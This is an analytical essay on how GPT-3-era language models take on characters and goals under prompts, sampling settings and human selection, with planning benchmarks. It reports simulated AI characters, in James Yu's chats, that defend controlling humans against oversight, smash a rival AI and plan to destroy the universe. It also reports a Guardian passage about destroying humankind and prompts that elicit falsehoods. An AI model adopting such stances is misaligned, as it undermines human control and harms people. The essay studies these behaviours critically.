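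The weights also depend on the goal. If the user changes the goal from collecting red buttons to ruining a rival, the text looks more like a cautionary tale, and the weights without a header might become 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The chance of success would then be 0.43 instead of 0.49, even if ruining a rival were no harder than collecting buttons within each kind of document. Someone who compared the two goals under the same frame could easily mistake this gap for a difference in skill.

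Almost any distribution can be written as a weighted average in many ways, so the formula alone does not explain how GPT-3 behaves. It would explain this if the network does in fact keep track of who or what probably produced the text so far.

### Andreas's toy encyclopedia

Andreas claims that a language model, while predicting the next word, sometimes forms an approximate and partial representation of the beliefs, desires and intentions of the likely writer, or of people in the text. He also claims that this representation influences what the model generates, much as a writer's intentions influence what they write.

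Andreas tested both claims on an imaginary encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. A-type authors believe one set of propositions, B-type authors believe a different set, and O-type authors believe everything in both, including the contradictions. Each article has a single author and lists propositions that the author believes. He generated 10,000 articles of length ten and trained an LSTM, an older kind of neural network than GPT-3, to predict them. The training data did not include the authors' types.

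He then had the network generate articles. Of these, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author and 36% only with an O-type author, close to the equal shares in the training data. The articles contradicted one another, so the network as a whole had no coherent view of the toy world, but about two thirds of the articles were individually coherent.

To find out whether the network represented the author, Andreas trained a simple classifier to read the author's type from the network's internal state at the fifth token. It classified about 98% of new articles correctly, which may be close to the best possible accuracy. Suppose that the two sets of propositions are equally large and do not overlap, and that each token is one proposition. An O-type author will then draw the first five propositions from the same set in one article out of 16, and these openings look exactly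 like those of an A-type or B-type author. The best possible classifier would get only those articles wrong. They make up one in 48 of all articles, so it would be right 97.9% of the time.

To test the second claim, he set the network's starting state to the average of its states on A-type articles. The network then produced A-type propositions 89% of the time and O-type propositions the rest of the time. This shows that the state causally affects the output.

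The experiment gives the mixture account limited support, because the toy authors differ only in their beliefs and have no goals for the network to infer. Andreas also steered the network by setting its internal state, which users of GPT-3's API could not do. The 98% result is more relevant to prompting than the 89% result, because in that case the network had inferred the author's type from text alone. In real documents, a novelist may give the steward a goal that she finds repellent, so a model has to infer the writer and the character separately. The characters in real documents also don't fall into three distinct, equally common types.

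To get from the toy to real text, Andreas proposes a process that does include goals. An agent with beliefs $B$ and desires $D$ comes from some population, forms an intention $I$ and produces an utterance $U$:

$$(B,D)\sim p_{\text{agent}},\qquad I\sim p_{\text{intention}}(\cdot\mid B,D),\qquad U\sim p_{\text{utterance}}(\cdot\mid I).$$

The training text contains only utterances, and a language model is a smoothed version of their distribution. The model starts without a commitment to any particular beliefs. If it happens to write "the best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is", it has to finish the sentence as someone who believes rutabagas are sentient would. A person's goal enters the text in the same way, and a frame that states the goal provides it from the start instead of leaving it to chance.

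Some evidence from real text supports parts of this. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and fixing its value made the network generate favourable or hostile reviews. Wanting to praise a product counts as an intention, if a simple one. Andreas also describes work by Li and colleagues on transformers, the type of network used in GPT-3. They edited the models' internal representation of a beaker so that it counted as empty, and the models never then wrote an instruction to pour it out.

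Both results are about fairly small things, an attitude to a product and the state of a beaker. Neither shows a network inferring a long-term aim from a frame and working out what serves it. Andreas's evidence about desires comes from prompts for truthful and untruthful answers, and he lists missing memory and planning among the shortcomings of current models. The mixture account seems to be a good explanation of why frames change the character, but applying it to goals was probably still mostly extrapolation in 2022.

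### The assistant as one of these characters

The friendly AI assistant also began as a character in a frame. AI Dungeon let players write their own scenarios from December 2019, when the game still ran on GPT-2. One player later recalled that one of the most popular scenarios was a conversation between a human and an advanced AI who was "friendly and very helpful". tra38's collection includes a later version for GPT-3, in which the assistant is helpful, creative, clever and very friendly, and admits when it is speculating. The same collection has an AI with an acerbic wit and little respect for people, set up in almost the same way. The helpful assistant had no special status at that time, since a user could get an AI that insulted its users by typing in different adjectives.

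The AI company Anthropic turned this into a research method. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell and colleagues (2021) gave language models a prompt of about 4,600 words containing 14 invented conversations between people and an AI assistant. Two team members had written the prompt without much planning. The models took on the assistant's style and persona. Without the prompt, they did not keep to a dialogue format.

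Description and demonstration serve different purposes in the prompt. *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, posted on GitHub by jareddk, opens with a paragraph about the assistant's aims. In this description, the AI tries to be helpful, polite and honest, among other things, and it avoids misleading people, but it does not let caution get too much in the way of being useful. A reader couldn't tell from this how the assistant would behave when two of these aims conflict.

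In one of the conversations, a person asks about the Bangladeshi general election of June 1996. The assistant suggests looking it up, because its memory is hazy and it does not want to mislead anyone. When the person says they have no internet access, it gives the result as far as it remembers and asks them to double-check. In another, it recommends a poem by Yeats, misspelling "hare" in the title as "hair", then recites the poem and admits that it may not have remembered it correctly. Whether or not the misspelling was deliberate, the exchange gives the model an example of an assistant that offers its best attempt and admits its doubts. People wrote all of these lines, so the character's honesty at first came from its writers, as it does for an honest character in a novel.

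Askell and colleagues distinguished this method from training the model further on the same conversations. A prompt leaves the network unchanged and uses $P(X\mid C)$, the probability of a text $X$ given the context $C$. Further training changes $P(X)$ itself, the probability of the text in general. In the button collector's case, a log about red buttons in the prompt makes the next entry likely to concern red buttons, whereas training on many such logs would make buttons more likely to appear in any text the model produces.

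A prompt of this length takes up space that the conversation could use. At 4,600 words, it would have been about three times too long for GPT-3's context window. The team therefore also tried context distillation, in which they trained a model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as it would have given with it. This made the character part of the network, so a user could no longer remove it by deleting some text. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) went further and describes a fully tuned assistant, trained on people's preferences between responses.

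Even 4,600 words leave most of a character unspecified. nostalgebraist (2025) argues in *the void* that the assistant was badly underspecified from the beginning. A commenter on *the void* compares the model to someone who has agreed to write the part of an alien called a "xyzzy" in a dialogue. The writer knows the alien's home planet, its climate and some things xyzzys commonly say. When the other character asks about the xyzzy's favourite video games, or why it wants to talk to humans at all, the writer has to make something up and build on it.

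The description removes rude or dishonest characters from the mixture and leaves many who are polite and honest but want different things. The assistant's first answer about video games, or about why it talks to humans, removes some more. So a frame can state the assistant's goal clearly and still leave open what else it wants, and part of that depends on which words the model samples next.

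## Sampling, selecting and keeping the character going

OpenAI's API had several settings that let the user adjust how the program draws those words. Any of them can change how a character behaves, but a transcript usually does not show them. Inframethodology's *Are Language Models Deprived of Electric Sleep?*, a blog post about a writing experiment, lists them. The experiment used the tuned text-davinci-002 with a temperature of 0.77, a top-p of 0.9, frequency and presence penalties of 0.95 each, and a "best of" setting of 18.

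### What the settings do to a character

Temperature makes the draw more or less adventurous. If the model gives token $x$ the probability $p(x)$, then at temperature $T$ the program draws it with probability

$$p_T(x)=\frac{p(x)^{1/T}}{\sum_y p(y)^{1/T}}.$$

Suppose the steward is alone with the sleeping king, and the next word can only be "bows" (probability 0.6), "prays" (0.3) or "strikes" (0.1). A temperature of 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 the chance that he strikes falls to about 2%, and at 2 it rises to about 19%. A low temperature therefore produces the steward most typical of such stories. A high one produces a bolder steward for a sentence or two, but it also makes every other unlikely word more likely, including nonsensical ones, so the story soon becomes incoherent. Temperature doesn't control boldness very precisely because it acts on one token at a time, and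 a steward who bows may still go on to murder the king.

Nucleus sampling, or top-p, removes unlikely words. The program ranks the tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, and draws only from those. With $p$ at 0.9, "bows" and "prays" are enough to reach the threshold, so the steward never strikes at this point, however often the user reruns the prompt. This is mostly harmless in fiction, since the removed words are largely gibberish. But someone counting how often stewards turn violent would record zero, even though the model assigned violence a probability of one in ten.

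Repetition penalties make a token less likely once it has come up. The API had a presence penalty, which applies once, and a frequency penalty, which grows with each further use. If a token has already come up $c$ times, with $c$ at least 1, the program multiplies its weight by $e^{-(ac+b)}$, where $a$ is the frequency penalty and $b$ the presence penalty, and then rescales the weights. With both penalties at 0.95 and a temperature of 1, a token that has come up four times keeps less than 1% of its weight. The collector of red buttons needs the word "buttons" most, so the penalties may well make her switch to beads even though nothing in the story calls for it. Without any penalty, however, base models tend to fall into loops, as davinci did in some runs of the attorney's story.

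A stop sequence is a string of characters that ends the continuation as soon as the model generates it. In an interview, the obvious choice is the interviewer's name, so that the user, not the model, writes the next question. A line break also works, but it cuts off a plan after the first paragraph, which may make the planner look less capable.

Best-of ranking generates several continuations and returns only the one with the highest probability under the model. With the setting at 18, the user never sees the other 17. This can help when a question has one right answer, but for a character it favours the conventional version of whatever the frame suggests. With davinci, it also made loops and memorised passages more common.

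### Selection, measured in bits

Best-of ranking doesn't measure whether the character is still pursuing the goal, but a person reading the continuations can select for that. In 2020, people often selected outputs by hand. *The Generative Age*, an essay about AI-made entertainment, describes GPT-3's text as generally coherent for only a paragraph or two, but surprisingly good if a person generates several paragraphs and picks the best.

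A writer who made poems with GPT-2 and GPT-3 estimated that, once the prompt worked, one in every three to five GPT-3 poems was worth showing. For GPT-2, the estimate was one in 50 to 100, even after further training on poetry. These are one person's impressions, and they exclude the prompts the writer abandoned.

Selection can be measured in bits. Choosing one of $n$ continuations is $\log_2 n$ bits, so choosing one of four is 2 bits, and twenty such choices are 40. Choosing among $n$ samples can make a given result at most $n$ times as likely as it would be without selection, so 40 bits can make a story up to $2^{40}$ (about a trillion) times as likely. GPT-3's poems took about 2 bits of selection each, and GPT-2's took about 6.

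Suppose a character has a goal, half of all continuations keep to it, and one lapse spoils the story. Without selection, a run of twenty steps stays on the goal with probability $(1/2)^{20}$, or about one in a million. If the user generates four continuations at each step and needs only one that keeps to the goal, each step succeeds with probability $1-(1/2)^4=15/16$, and the whole run with probability $(15/16)^{20}$, or 27.5%. The table also covers two better models.

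| Continuations that keep to the goal | Twenty steps without selection | Twenty steps, one acceptable choice needed among four |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million | 27.5% |
| 80% | 1.2% | 96.8% |
| 90% | 12% | 99.8% |

Without selection, the 90% model finishes ten times as often as the 80% model. Selection nearly eliminates this difference, so a reader who saw only selected transcripts could not tell the two models apart.

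The work involved is also surprisingly small. If the user of the 50% model keeps generating at each step until something acceptable comes up, that takes two tries per step on average, or about 40 continuations for the whole story. Getting the same story by repeating whole runs without selection would take about a million runs. And keeping to the goal does not use up all the selection. Raising the chance from one in a million to 27.5% accounts for about 18 of the 40 bits, which leaves up to 22 for choosing the wittier reply or the cleverer plan. (All of this treats the steps as independent. In practice a character who has slipped once is probably more likely to slip again, which gives even more weight to choosing early.)

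The rejected continuations can be quite different from the published ones. One blogger who had used GPT-3 to interview a simulated Eliezer Yudkowsky later posted five unselected replies to each of two prompts. The second prompt praised the movement Yudkowsky helped found for offering tools to seek the truth. One reply was just "Yes". In another, the simulated Yudkowsky recommended his book, broke off before giving its title, and then doubted that reason ever persuades anyone. This is an odd belief for the character, and the blogger could remove it by choosing another reply. A reader complained of feeling misled because the selection had hidden how bad GPT-3 was at keeping a long conversation consistent.

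Janus built a tool called Loom to make this kind of selection efficient. It displays a text as a tree, in which each continuation is a branch that the user can follow, abandon or return to. The tool's GitHub page, *loom* (socketteer), lists commands for generating any number of continuations from one point, replacing a single token with another that the model might have drawn, and saving an edit as a new branch beside the original. *Multiversal views on language models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) explains the idea behind such interfaces, in which a language model generates many possible futures for the same text and the writer explores them.

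Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' GPT Wrangling* quotes a story made this way, in the style of a well-known Harry Potter fan fiction. A professor explains a magic book that holds many branching stories and spirits who are aware only on its pages, and the characters seem close to working out that they are in such a book. Scott Alexander calls it a "rigged demo" because Janus spent a long time choosing among branches and picked a favourite, and Alexander then quoted the best parts.

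Janus often published the number of bits of selection alongside a story, though apparently not for this one. Commenters on Astral Codex Ten disagreed about what the number should include. One imagined a writer who gets a decent result after 4 bits of selection, searches through hundreds more sentences, finds nothing better and publishes the early version. The commenter argued that calling this 4 bits ignores most of the search. Another replied that the count does follow the process, because each choice of one in four adds 2 bits.

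Four bits seems right as a measure of how much help GPT-3 needed to produce that particular text. But the writer would have published something better if they had found it, so anyone who judges GPT-3 by its published stories has to account for the whole search. Publishing the branches would let readers judge for themselves. Loom saves a tree as a single file, which still contains the rejected continuations unless the user has deleted them.

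### How the goal drops out, and how users kept it in

Selection can only favour the goal if some continuations still pursue it, and in a long text the goal may no longer be in the model's input. If the frame takes up 150 tokens and each step adds 100, the text outgrows GPT-3's context window after about eighteen steps. The user or the software then has to cut the beginning, which is where the goal usually is. In AI Dungeon, with its limit of roughly 1,000 tokens, this would happen after eight or nine steps.

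The character does not necessarily change when the opening drops out of the context window. If the last thousand words show a woman buying red buttons, the likely continuation is that she buys more. But recent text tends to record what a character is doing more fully than why. Suppose the steward wants the throne so that he can end a war, and has spent the last few pages bribing guards. Once the text about the war is out of the window, the model may well give him a new reason for the bribes, such as greed. A reader who remembers the beginning may mistake this for a subtle, intentional portrait of corruption.

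The simplest remedy is to repeat the goal in the story. The steward can mention the war to an accomplice every few pages, or the narrator can report news from the front. This needs no special software, but it produces characters who talk about their aims more than most people do.

AI Dungeon's memory field keeps a reminder about the character in the model's input but out of the story. The field takes up some of the context window, so a longer description of the character leaves less room for recent events.

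The user can save more space by replacing the older part of the text with a summary of a few sentences. Reynolds and McDonell suggest summaries and a memory system as ways around the limited context window. Whoever writes the summary has to decide what the character wanted, which may not be obvious from a long story. If the model writes it, a mistake about the goal will carry over into everything that follows.

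Loom has a hidden memory too, and according to socketteer the user can change it at each point in the tree. So a steward could want peace on one branch and revenge on another, with nothing in the visible text to explain the difference. A character may also keep one goal for ten thousand words because a person wrote it down and a program kept adding it to the prompt.

### James Yu's superintelligent characters

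James Yu's *Possible futures of the singularity* contains three short stories and conversations about them. Each story imagines the singularity, when machines become far more intelligent than people. Yu gave Sudowrite the premise and a few paragraphs, and it generated possible continuations. It is uncertain exactly which model Sudowrite used. Yu also prompted GPT-3 to play each story's superintelligent AI and chatted with it about the passages. The replies are labeled with GPT-3's name, so it is clear which side of the conversation the model wrote.

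In the first story, "Bits of Sand", people eat computers smaller than grains of sand, which an AI uses to manage their moods and needs. Yu asks the character for its ultimate goal. It replies "For humanity to flourish", and in the next sentence looks forward to a time when the humans have died and blissful superintelligences fill the universe.

The character is more consistent when Yu proposes a human council to govern the grains. It calls this perfectly reasonable and says it knows exactly whom to pick. Yu objects that humans should choose the members, and it responds that anyone they trusted would have a conflict of interest. When he asks only for a vote, it says this amounts to asking it not to manage the grains at all. For about a dozen replies it defends its control over people for their own good, with a different argument nearly every time. Elsewhere, though, it says it doesn't believe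 in happiness or sadness, so it is unclear what it is managing.

In the second story, "On Standby", the AI retreats to an island and refuses to help, telling world leaders to use their best judgment. When people build a second AI that would help them, the first one smashes it. Yu protests that it had promised not to interfere. The character answers that the promise covered only natural processes, and that building another AI is not natural. It adds that it acted to protect people from a dangerous path. This is a decent excuse, but it gives the character a different aim, since in the rest of the story it had refused to protect people from their own mistakes. Later it says that humanity would be best served if it did not exist, and Yu points out that it hasn't destroyed itself.

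Some of its other replies have little to do with any goal. Asked about the bones around its throne, it says it thought they looked cool, then argues for dry ice. It compares asking for help to holding a metal cup by the wrong end, and Yu gives up trying to follow.

In the third story, "Decipher", the AI splits into warring factions. Yu opens one conversation by complaining that destroying the universe is a B-movie villain's plan. The character agrees but defends the plan, saying that the universe is an atrocity. In another conversation, it says that its faction wants a more ethical world where humans have equal standing. When Yu reminds it of the plan to destroy the universe, it assures him that it respects the humans who will survive. It expects humans to thrive in the new universe, but when Yu asks it to transfer the people alive now, it says that human consciousness will be too dispersed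 to exist there.

The character also changes rank to suit the question. Yu suggests taking computing time away from any faction that kills people, and it promises to pass the idea up the chain of command. When Yu says he thought it was the leader, it answers that it is only a task manager acting for its creators, who are humans.

The three aims are clearly different: managing people's happiness, leaving people alone, and replacing the universe. This is reasonable evidence of range, at least for whichever model Sudowrite was using. But much of the difference came from Yu, who supplied the premises and whose questions often contained the character's next position. When he tells the AI of "Bits of Sand" that he is glad it has seen the error of its ways, it agrees at once and says it is taking its pleasures away from people. When he then asks whether it was all for nothing, it says it was for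 good.

All three characters also claim to be acting for humanity's benefit, even the one that wants to end the universe. This could be a default of the model. It could just as easily come from the questions, because Yu keeps raising moral objections, which are likely to draw a moral defence. To tell which, he would need to ask the same characters about something else, such as how they plan to achieve their goals. He asks this once, about the destruction of the universe, and is told that the faction will disperse it into countless small pieces. He didn't publish how many replies he discarded, if any.

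### The Guardian's essay

In September 2020, the Guardian published an article by GPT-3. The editors set its aim in the prompt, which asked for a short opinion piece on why humans have nothing to fear from AI. They also supplied an opening in which the narrator introduces itself as an artificial intelligence and promises to convince the reader not to worry. GPT-3 produced eight essays. The editors combined what they considered the best parts of each, cut lines and paragraphs, changed the order in places, and explained this in a note below the article.

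Choosing one of eight whole essays would have been 3 bits of selection. Combining passages from them allows far more, since an editor who builds a piece from ten passages, with eight candidates for each, makes 30 bits of selection before any cutting or reordering. Yu's characters had to answer whatever he asked next, and their contradictions are visible. The Guardian's narrator faced no questions, and the editors could remove any paragraph that worked against its argument. They still published a passage in which the narrator says that it won't be able to avoid destroying humankind, because humans will program it to pursue misguided goals. They may have found this passage too interesting to cut.

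## Testing whether the character could achieve its goal

The Guardian's narrator only had to argue for its aim, and an argument in an essay cannot fail the way a bribe can. Most of the characters described so far are in the same position. To judge how well a character pursues a goal, we have to distinguish between stating the goal, narrating a plan for it, and acting on it in a world where the action can fail. The collector states her goal when she says she loves red buttons, and she narrates a plan when she decides to offer the tailor double the price. She acts on the goal only if something other than the language model determines whether he sells.

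In a story, the model also writes how other characters respond, so a tailor may accept a hopeless offer or turn down a generous one. According to *Simulators*, the network will just as readily write obstacles that foil a character for the sake of the story. Success or failure in a story is therefore poor evidence of the character's skill.

In a good example of a narrated plan, Syd eats a colleague's lunch and refills the lunchbox with crisps from a vending machine. The plan fits what Syd wants and knows. But the sample that Andreas printed ends before the colleague opens the lunchbox, and most people would notice that their lunch had been replaced.

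### A chess game with nobody to enforce the rules

The gap between narrating and acting is easiest to see in chess, because the rules are exact. A commenter on *Simulators* gave GPT-3 the opening moves 1.e4 c5 2.d4 cxd4, and it continued the game in proper notation to move 37. The commenter thought it kept track of the board, played excellent moves for a while, and made illegal moves only toward the end.

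The first impossible move comes much earlier. GPT-3's first 21 moves, counting both sides, are legal, though one doesn't specify which of two rooks is moving. Then Black's queen moves to c8, where Black's own bishop has stood since the start of the game. White replies with a capture on c7, the square the queen has just left, and the queen recaptures there. The text continues like this for more than twenty further moves.

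Twenty-one legal moves are impressive for a network that learned chess only from text. But a chess program would have rejected the queen's illegal move and required another. Without that check, the transcript still looks like a game, and a reader can find the error only by replaying the moves. Most characters' plans can't be checked this way because they contain no notation to replay.

### The radioactive smuggler

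*Simulators* illustrates planning with a prompt that casts the model as a desperate smuggler who has to carry a giant bucket of glowing radioactive material across several guarded borders for Al Qaeda. According to the passage, the AI will then work out how to contact the group, pay the first bribe and get a visa. It adds that no such chain of events occurs anywhere in the training text, so the model must be reasoning about possible worlds.

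GPT-3 very probably wrote this passage. Janus notes at the start of the essay that some excerpts come from GPT-3, prompted with an early outline. The log of that session, published with *Simulators*, contains the smuggler passage almost word for word. The log records 1,455 tokens, about the length of all the prose below the outline. The outline already included the point that GPT's output shows "reasoning and agentic behavior", followed by a placeholder for examples, which GPT-3 seems to have filled in.

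The passage is therefore a prediction of what a model would do with a smuggler's prompt, not an actual plan, and the essay does not include a continuation of that prompt. The steps are little more than headings, since the passage mentions a bribe but not whom to pay or how much. Somebody could run the prompt and might well get a good plan, but the model would still be inventing the border guards in the continuation. Janus footnoted the claim about the training text with only "citation needed".

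The log also records 197 bits of selection, or about one choice between two continuations for every seven tokens. It lists the model only as GPT-3, which by 2022 could mean davinci or a tuned version.

The essay's next paragraph, from the same log, compares GPT to an agnostic politician who can argue for either party without believing in anything. This comparison is weak evidence for goal-neutrality, because the outline given to GPT-3 already included the claim that GPT was "not an agent".

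### Household plans in a simulator

Some researchers used something outside the model to decide whether the goal could be achieved. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Planners* (Huang, Abbeel and colleagues, 2022) tested whether the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, without further training, could plan 88 new chores in VirtualHome, a simulated household. Each prompt contained one example chore with its steps, followed by the name of a new chore, such as "make breakfast".

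Ten people judged whether each plan's steps could complete the chore, and the simulator checked whether the steps could be carried out in seven different homes. The simulator accepts 42 basic actions, such as walking and opening, and enforces simple constraints. For example, a character cannot take milk from a closed fridge.

The human evaluators judged 78% of GPT-3's plans correct, compared with 70% of plans that other people had written for the same chores. The gap is within the margin of error, and the human planners had to use a restrictive interface, although Huang and colleagues describe GPT-3's plans as surpassing the human ones. The simulator could carry out only 8% of GPT-3's plans.

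Many of these failures came from wording. GPT-3 might write "open TV" where the simulator required "switch on TV", or "microwave the chocolate milk", which did not match any object the simulator recognised. Other plans suited the real world but not the simulated one. A sensible way to order a pizza is to find a shop online and check out, but the closest plan people had written for VirtualHome was to walk to a computer, switch it on and type.

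Most individual steps may have been acceptable despite the low score, because small errors add up over a long plan. GPT-3's plans averaged 9.7 steps. If each step independently had about a 77% chance of being acceptable, the result would still be about 8% (0.77^9.7 ≈ 0.08).

Huang and colleagues then added a second, smaller language model that translated each step into something the simulator allowed. GPT-3 proposed several wordings of the next step, and the system compared each with a list of 47,522 permitted steps. It chose the permitted step $a$ with the highest value of

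$$\max_{\hat a}\,\bigl[\,C(f(\hat a),f(a))+\beta\,P(\hat a)\,\bigr],$$

where $\hat a$ is a wording proposed by GPT-3, $f$ turns a phrase into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, $C$ measures how similar two such lists are, and $P$ is the average log-probability that GPT-3 gave to the tokens of its wording. The weight $\beta$ sets how much that probability counts. The system added the permitted step to the prompt before GPT-3 proposed the next one, so later steps followed from something the simulated person could do. It also replaced the fixed example with the most similar chore from a separate set of 204.

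| Planner | Judged correct | Could be carried out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 175 billion parameters, base | 78% | 8% |
| The same model with translation | 66% | 73% |
| GPT-3, 13 billion parameters, base | 49% | 26% |
| The same smaller model, trained further on household plans | 65% | 66% |
| People | 70% | 100% |

Translation made most plans possible to carry out but lowered their quality. The translator did badly on compound steps such as brushing teeth with a toothbrush and toothpaste, and some plans stopped too early because the simulator had no action close to the next step.

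The table also shows that a plan that runs may not achieve the character's goal. The smaller base model did better than the larger one in the simulator, but mostly because models of its size tended to ignore the new chore and repeat the example. GPT-2 did this even more often, and when asked how to go to sleep, it wrote only one step, "Go to bed".

These results probably overstate performance a little, because Huang and colleagues searched for good sampling settings and reported each method's best run. But they did not test plans in the simulator before choosing them, which would have given the model information it was not supposed to have. GPT-3 also received no information about the room or about failed steps. The experiment was therefore closer to narrating a plan than to acting on one, even though steps could fail in the simulator.

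### Stacking blocks

People judged whether the household plans were correct. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues point out that human judges of kitchen plans often accept a plan that sounds plausible but would not work. They chose a task that a computer can check completely. Coloured blocks stand on a table or on each other, and the planner has to arrange some of them in a given stack. It moves them with an arm that holds one block at a time.

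Each action has preconditions and effects. To pick up a block from the table, the arm must be empty and nothing may be on top of the block. Afterwards, the arm is holding the block, and the block is no longer on the table. A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold just before it is carried out and the goal is true at the end.

Suppose the red block is on the blue one and the goal is to reverse them. "Pick up the blue block and put it on the red one" sounds right but fails because the red block is in the way. The arm has to move the red block to the table first. This is easy for a person, but a model that mainly reproduces how instructions usually sound could easily miss the extra step.

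The prompt explained these rules, gave a few solved problems and ended with a new one. Valmeekam and colleagues tried two versions of GPT-3 as well as BLOOM, and used a program to check the plans. About 3% of the plans could be carried out and reached the goal. People given the same kind of problem did far better. The 3% is an average over base and tuned models rather than a score for davinci alone, but Valmeekam and colleagues report that neither the choice of model nor tuning made much difference.

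Some of the failed plans were still useful. LPG, a conventional planning program that repairs flawed plans by local search, could fix them with relative ease. People also planned slightly more accurately when they started from a model's plan. According to Valmeekam and colleagues, SayCan, a 2022 system in which a language model suggests a robot's actions, likewise relies on another component to vet the suggestions. That component deserves part of the credit when the robot completes a task such as fetching a drink.

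*PlanBench* (2022), a fuller set of such tests, later reported results for text-davinci-002 and the more advanced GPT-4. Both tuned models did badly on most of the block problems. They did best at recognising a goal when the prompt reworded it. So a model can understand a character's goal quite well and still be unable to achieve it, which is a good reason not to infer skill from a clear and consistent statement of a goal.

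These experiments all gave the model tasks in worksheet-like prompts rather than characters like the steward or the collector, but they still bear on what characters can do. According to the prediction orthogonality thesis in *Simulators*, a predictor can simulate agents with any objective and any degree of competence up to the limit of the model's own power. If davinci cannot stack blocks under any prompt, a mastermind played by davinci can't stack them either, even if the narrator calls him brilliant.

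### When a failed prompt counts against the model

The words "under any prompt" matter because a bad prompt, too few examples or unsuitable settings can make GPT-3 fail at something it can do. Gwern Branwen's *GPT 3* (2020), a long account of experiments with the model, says that sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not its absence. Gwern compares this to an IQ test, which is hard to pass by accident and easy to fail on purpose. A child who dislikes the examiner may get a low score that is weak evidence of the child's ability.

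There was good evidence for the rule at the time. The critics Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis had used AI Dungeon to look for questions that GPT-3 would get wrong. When Douglas Summers-Stay gave the failed questions to GPT-3 directly, it solved half of them. *Simulators* similarly argues that, in any test, each prompt sets up a different test-taker, and researchers are unlikely to have found the best one.

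The rule also weakens the conclusion from the blocks experiment. Valmeekam and colleagues say their results confirm that language models cannot plan on their own, but in the basic test the models had to give the finished plan straight away. Gwern recommends making the model write out its reasoning, for example as a dialogue, because the network can only do a limited amount of computation before each token. The models might have scored well above 3% if the prompt had made them describe the table after every move. So the experiment shows only that they planned badly with this kind of prompt.

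But if no failure can count against the claim that GPT-3 has an ability, we can't use the claim to predict the result of the next test, and only successes can support it. Anyone who says that the smuggler could really get the bucket across the border has to show a smuggler doing something comparable in a world the model does not write.

The few valid plans in the block experiment don't prove by themselves that the models could plan, because choosing moves at random can also solve some problems. Suppose three blocks are on the table and the goal is to put the red one on the blue one. A program that chooses at random among the legal moves picks up the red block one time in three. It can then put the red block on the blue one, on the third block or back on the table, so it solves the problem one time in nine.

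The test also has to limit what the prompt may contain. A prompt that includes a complete solution to the same problem with different colours will probably work, but the user has then done the planning. We learn less about the character from a success when the prompt supplies more of the plan.

Failures can count as well, if there are enough of them and they differ enough. Suppose someone thinks GPT-3 has an ability with probability $p$, and that if it does, each sensible prompt has a chance $q$ of bringing it out. Assuming for simplicity that the prompts are independent and that luck plays no part, the probability after $n$ failed prompts is

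$$\frac{p(1-q)^n}{p(1-q)^n+(1-p)}.$$

With $p$ at 0.5 and $q$ at 0.3, one failure lowers the probability only to 41%, but ten independent failures lower it to about 3%. Prompts are rarely independent, however. A hundred block problems in the same format share any flaw in that format, so failing all of them is closer to the evidence from one failed prompt than from a hundred independent ones.

Gwern does accept some failures as evidence about a model's abilities. He asks critics to try several prompts, check the settings and look at where the output goes wrong. After ruling out the usual causes, such as a short context window or noisy sampling, he considers whether the model lacks the ability. One test was parity, which asks whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. However many examples he added, GPT-3 gave the two possible answers almost equal probability. This is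 much better evidence of inability than a wrong answer, because it shows that the examples had taught the model nothing about the task.

### What was missing

Andreas expected some failures to persist however good the prompt was. He wrote that, for robust decision-making, language models lacked a way to form new long-term memories, a way to solve planning problems, and the ability to reason about continuous perception and control. The last matters a great deal for a robot that has to pick up a cup but hardly at all for a diplomat in a transcript.

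The context window limits the model's memory. A person's beliefs, desires and intentions do not fit into a few thousand tokens, and Andreas notes that all his own examples involve very small parts of a character's state. The network's structure also limits planning. Standard planning algorithms explore many branches and run for as long as the problem requires, whereas a transformer does a fixed amount of computation for each token. It can write intermediate results into the text and build on them, as Gwern suggests, but these notes leave less room in the context window for the character.

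*Simulators* was more optimistic about what prediction could achieve. It disputes the assumption that a simulated character can be only as capable as the people it imitates, citing the Decision Transformer, a model that predicts the next action in a record of actions and rewards. According to the essay, this model matched the best results in offline reinforcement learning (learning from recorded behaviour), even though its training records were random. If this were right, a predictor could learn to perform well from examples of people performing badly, and a model trained on ordinary human schemes might be able to simulate a superhuman schemer.

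A commenter who had run experiments with the Decision Transformer corrected this, noting that the original paper used random data only in a toy example. In the commenter's tests on a standard set of simulated movement tasks, training the model on random data gave 4% of the performance that expert data gave. The general argument may still be sound, since a model can combine knowledge from many people and so have more than any one of them. But the essay's main example does not support it, and the result suggests that competent characters depend heavily on competent examples in the training data.

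In May 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, reported that they could complete tasks that take skilled people many hours. This shows that a system built around a language model can act on a goal for a long time. But the agents run on tuned models, so the results can't be applied to the steward and the smuggler, and they don't show how much a current base model could do with only a well-written frame.

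### Competence and the choice of goal

Something outside the model judged the results of the household and block experiments, but these experiments did not compare characters with opposing goals, so they do not test whether the model plays such characters with equal skill. Andreas discusses the closest thing to such a comparison, a set of questions by Lin and colleagues for which the most common answer on the internet is wrong.

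With an ordinary prompt, about 38% of the answers were true. The share rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a Professor Smith, who had thought carefully and wanted to answer truthfully. It fell below 20% when the prompt instead contained conspiracy theories and pseudoscience. The change came from the kind of person who seemed to be answering, since the prompts did not discuss the facts being asked about.

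If the conspiracy theorist's goal was to say false things, he succeeded more than 80% of the time, while Professor Smith succeeded at saying true things only 58% of the time. This doesn't mean the model is better at deception than at honesty, because saying false things was the easier goal. A question has many false answers and few true ones, and Lin and colleagues had chosen questions to which false answers are popular. The conspiracy theorist may not have been trying to deceive anyone either, since such a person usually believes what he says.

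Blocks avoid this problem because their colours are interchangeable. If both blocks start on the table, putting red on blue is as hard as putting blue on red. A researcher could write a kind king who wants one stack and a cruel king who wants the other, swap the colours in half of the runs, and count the valid plans for each king. A consistent difference between the kings would come from how they were described, since their tasks are equally hard.

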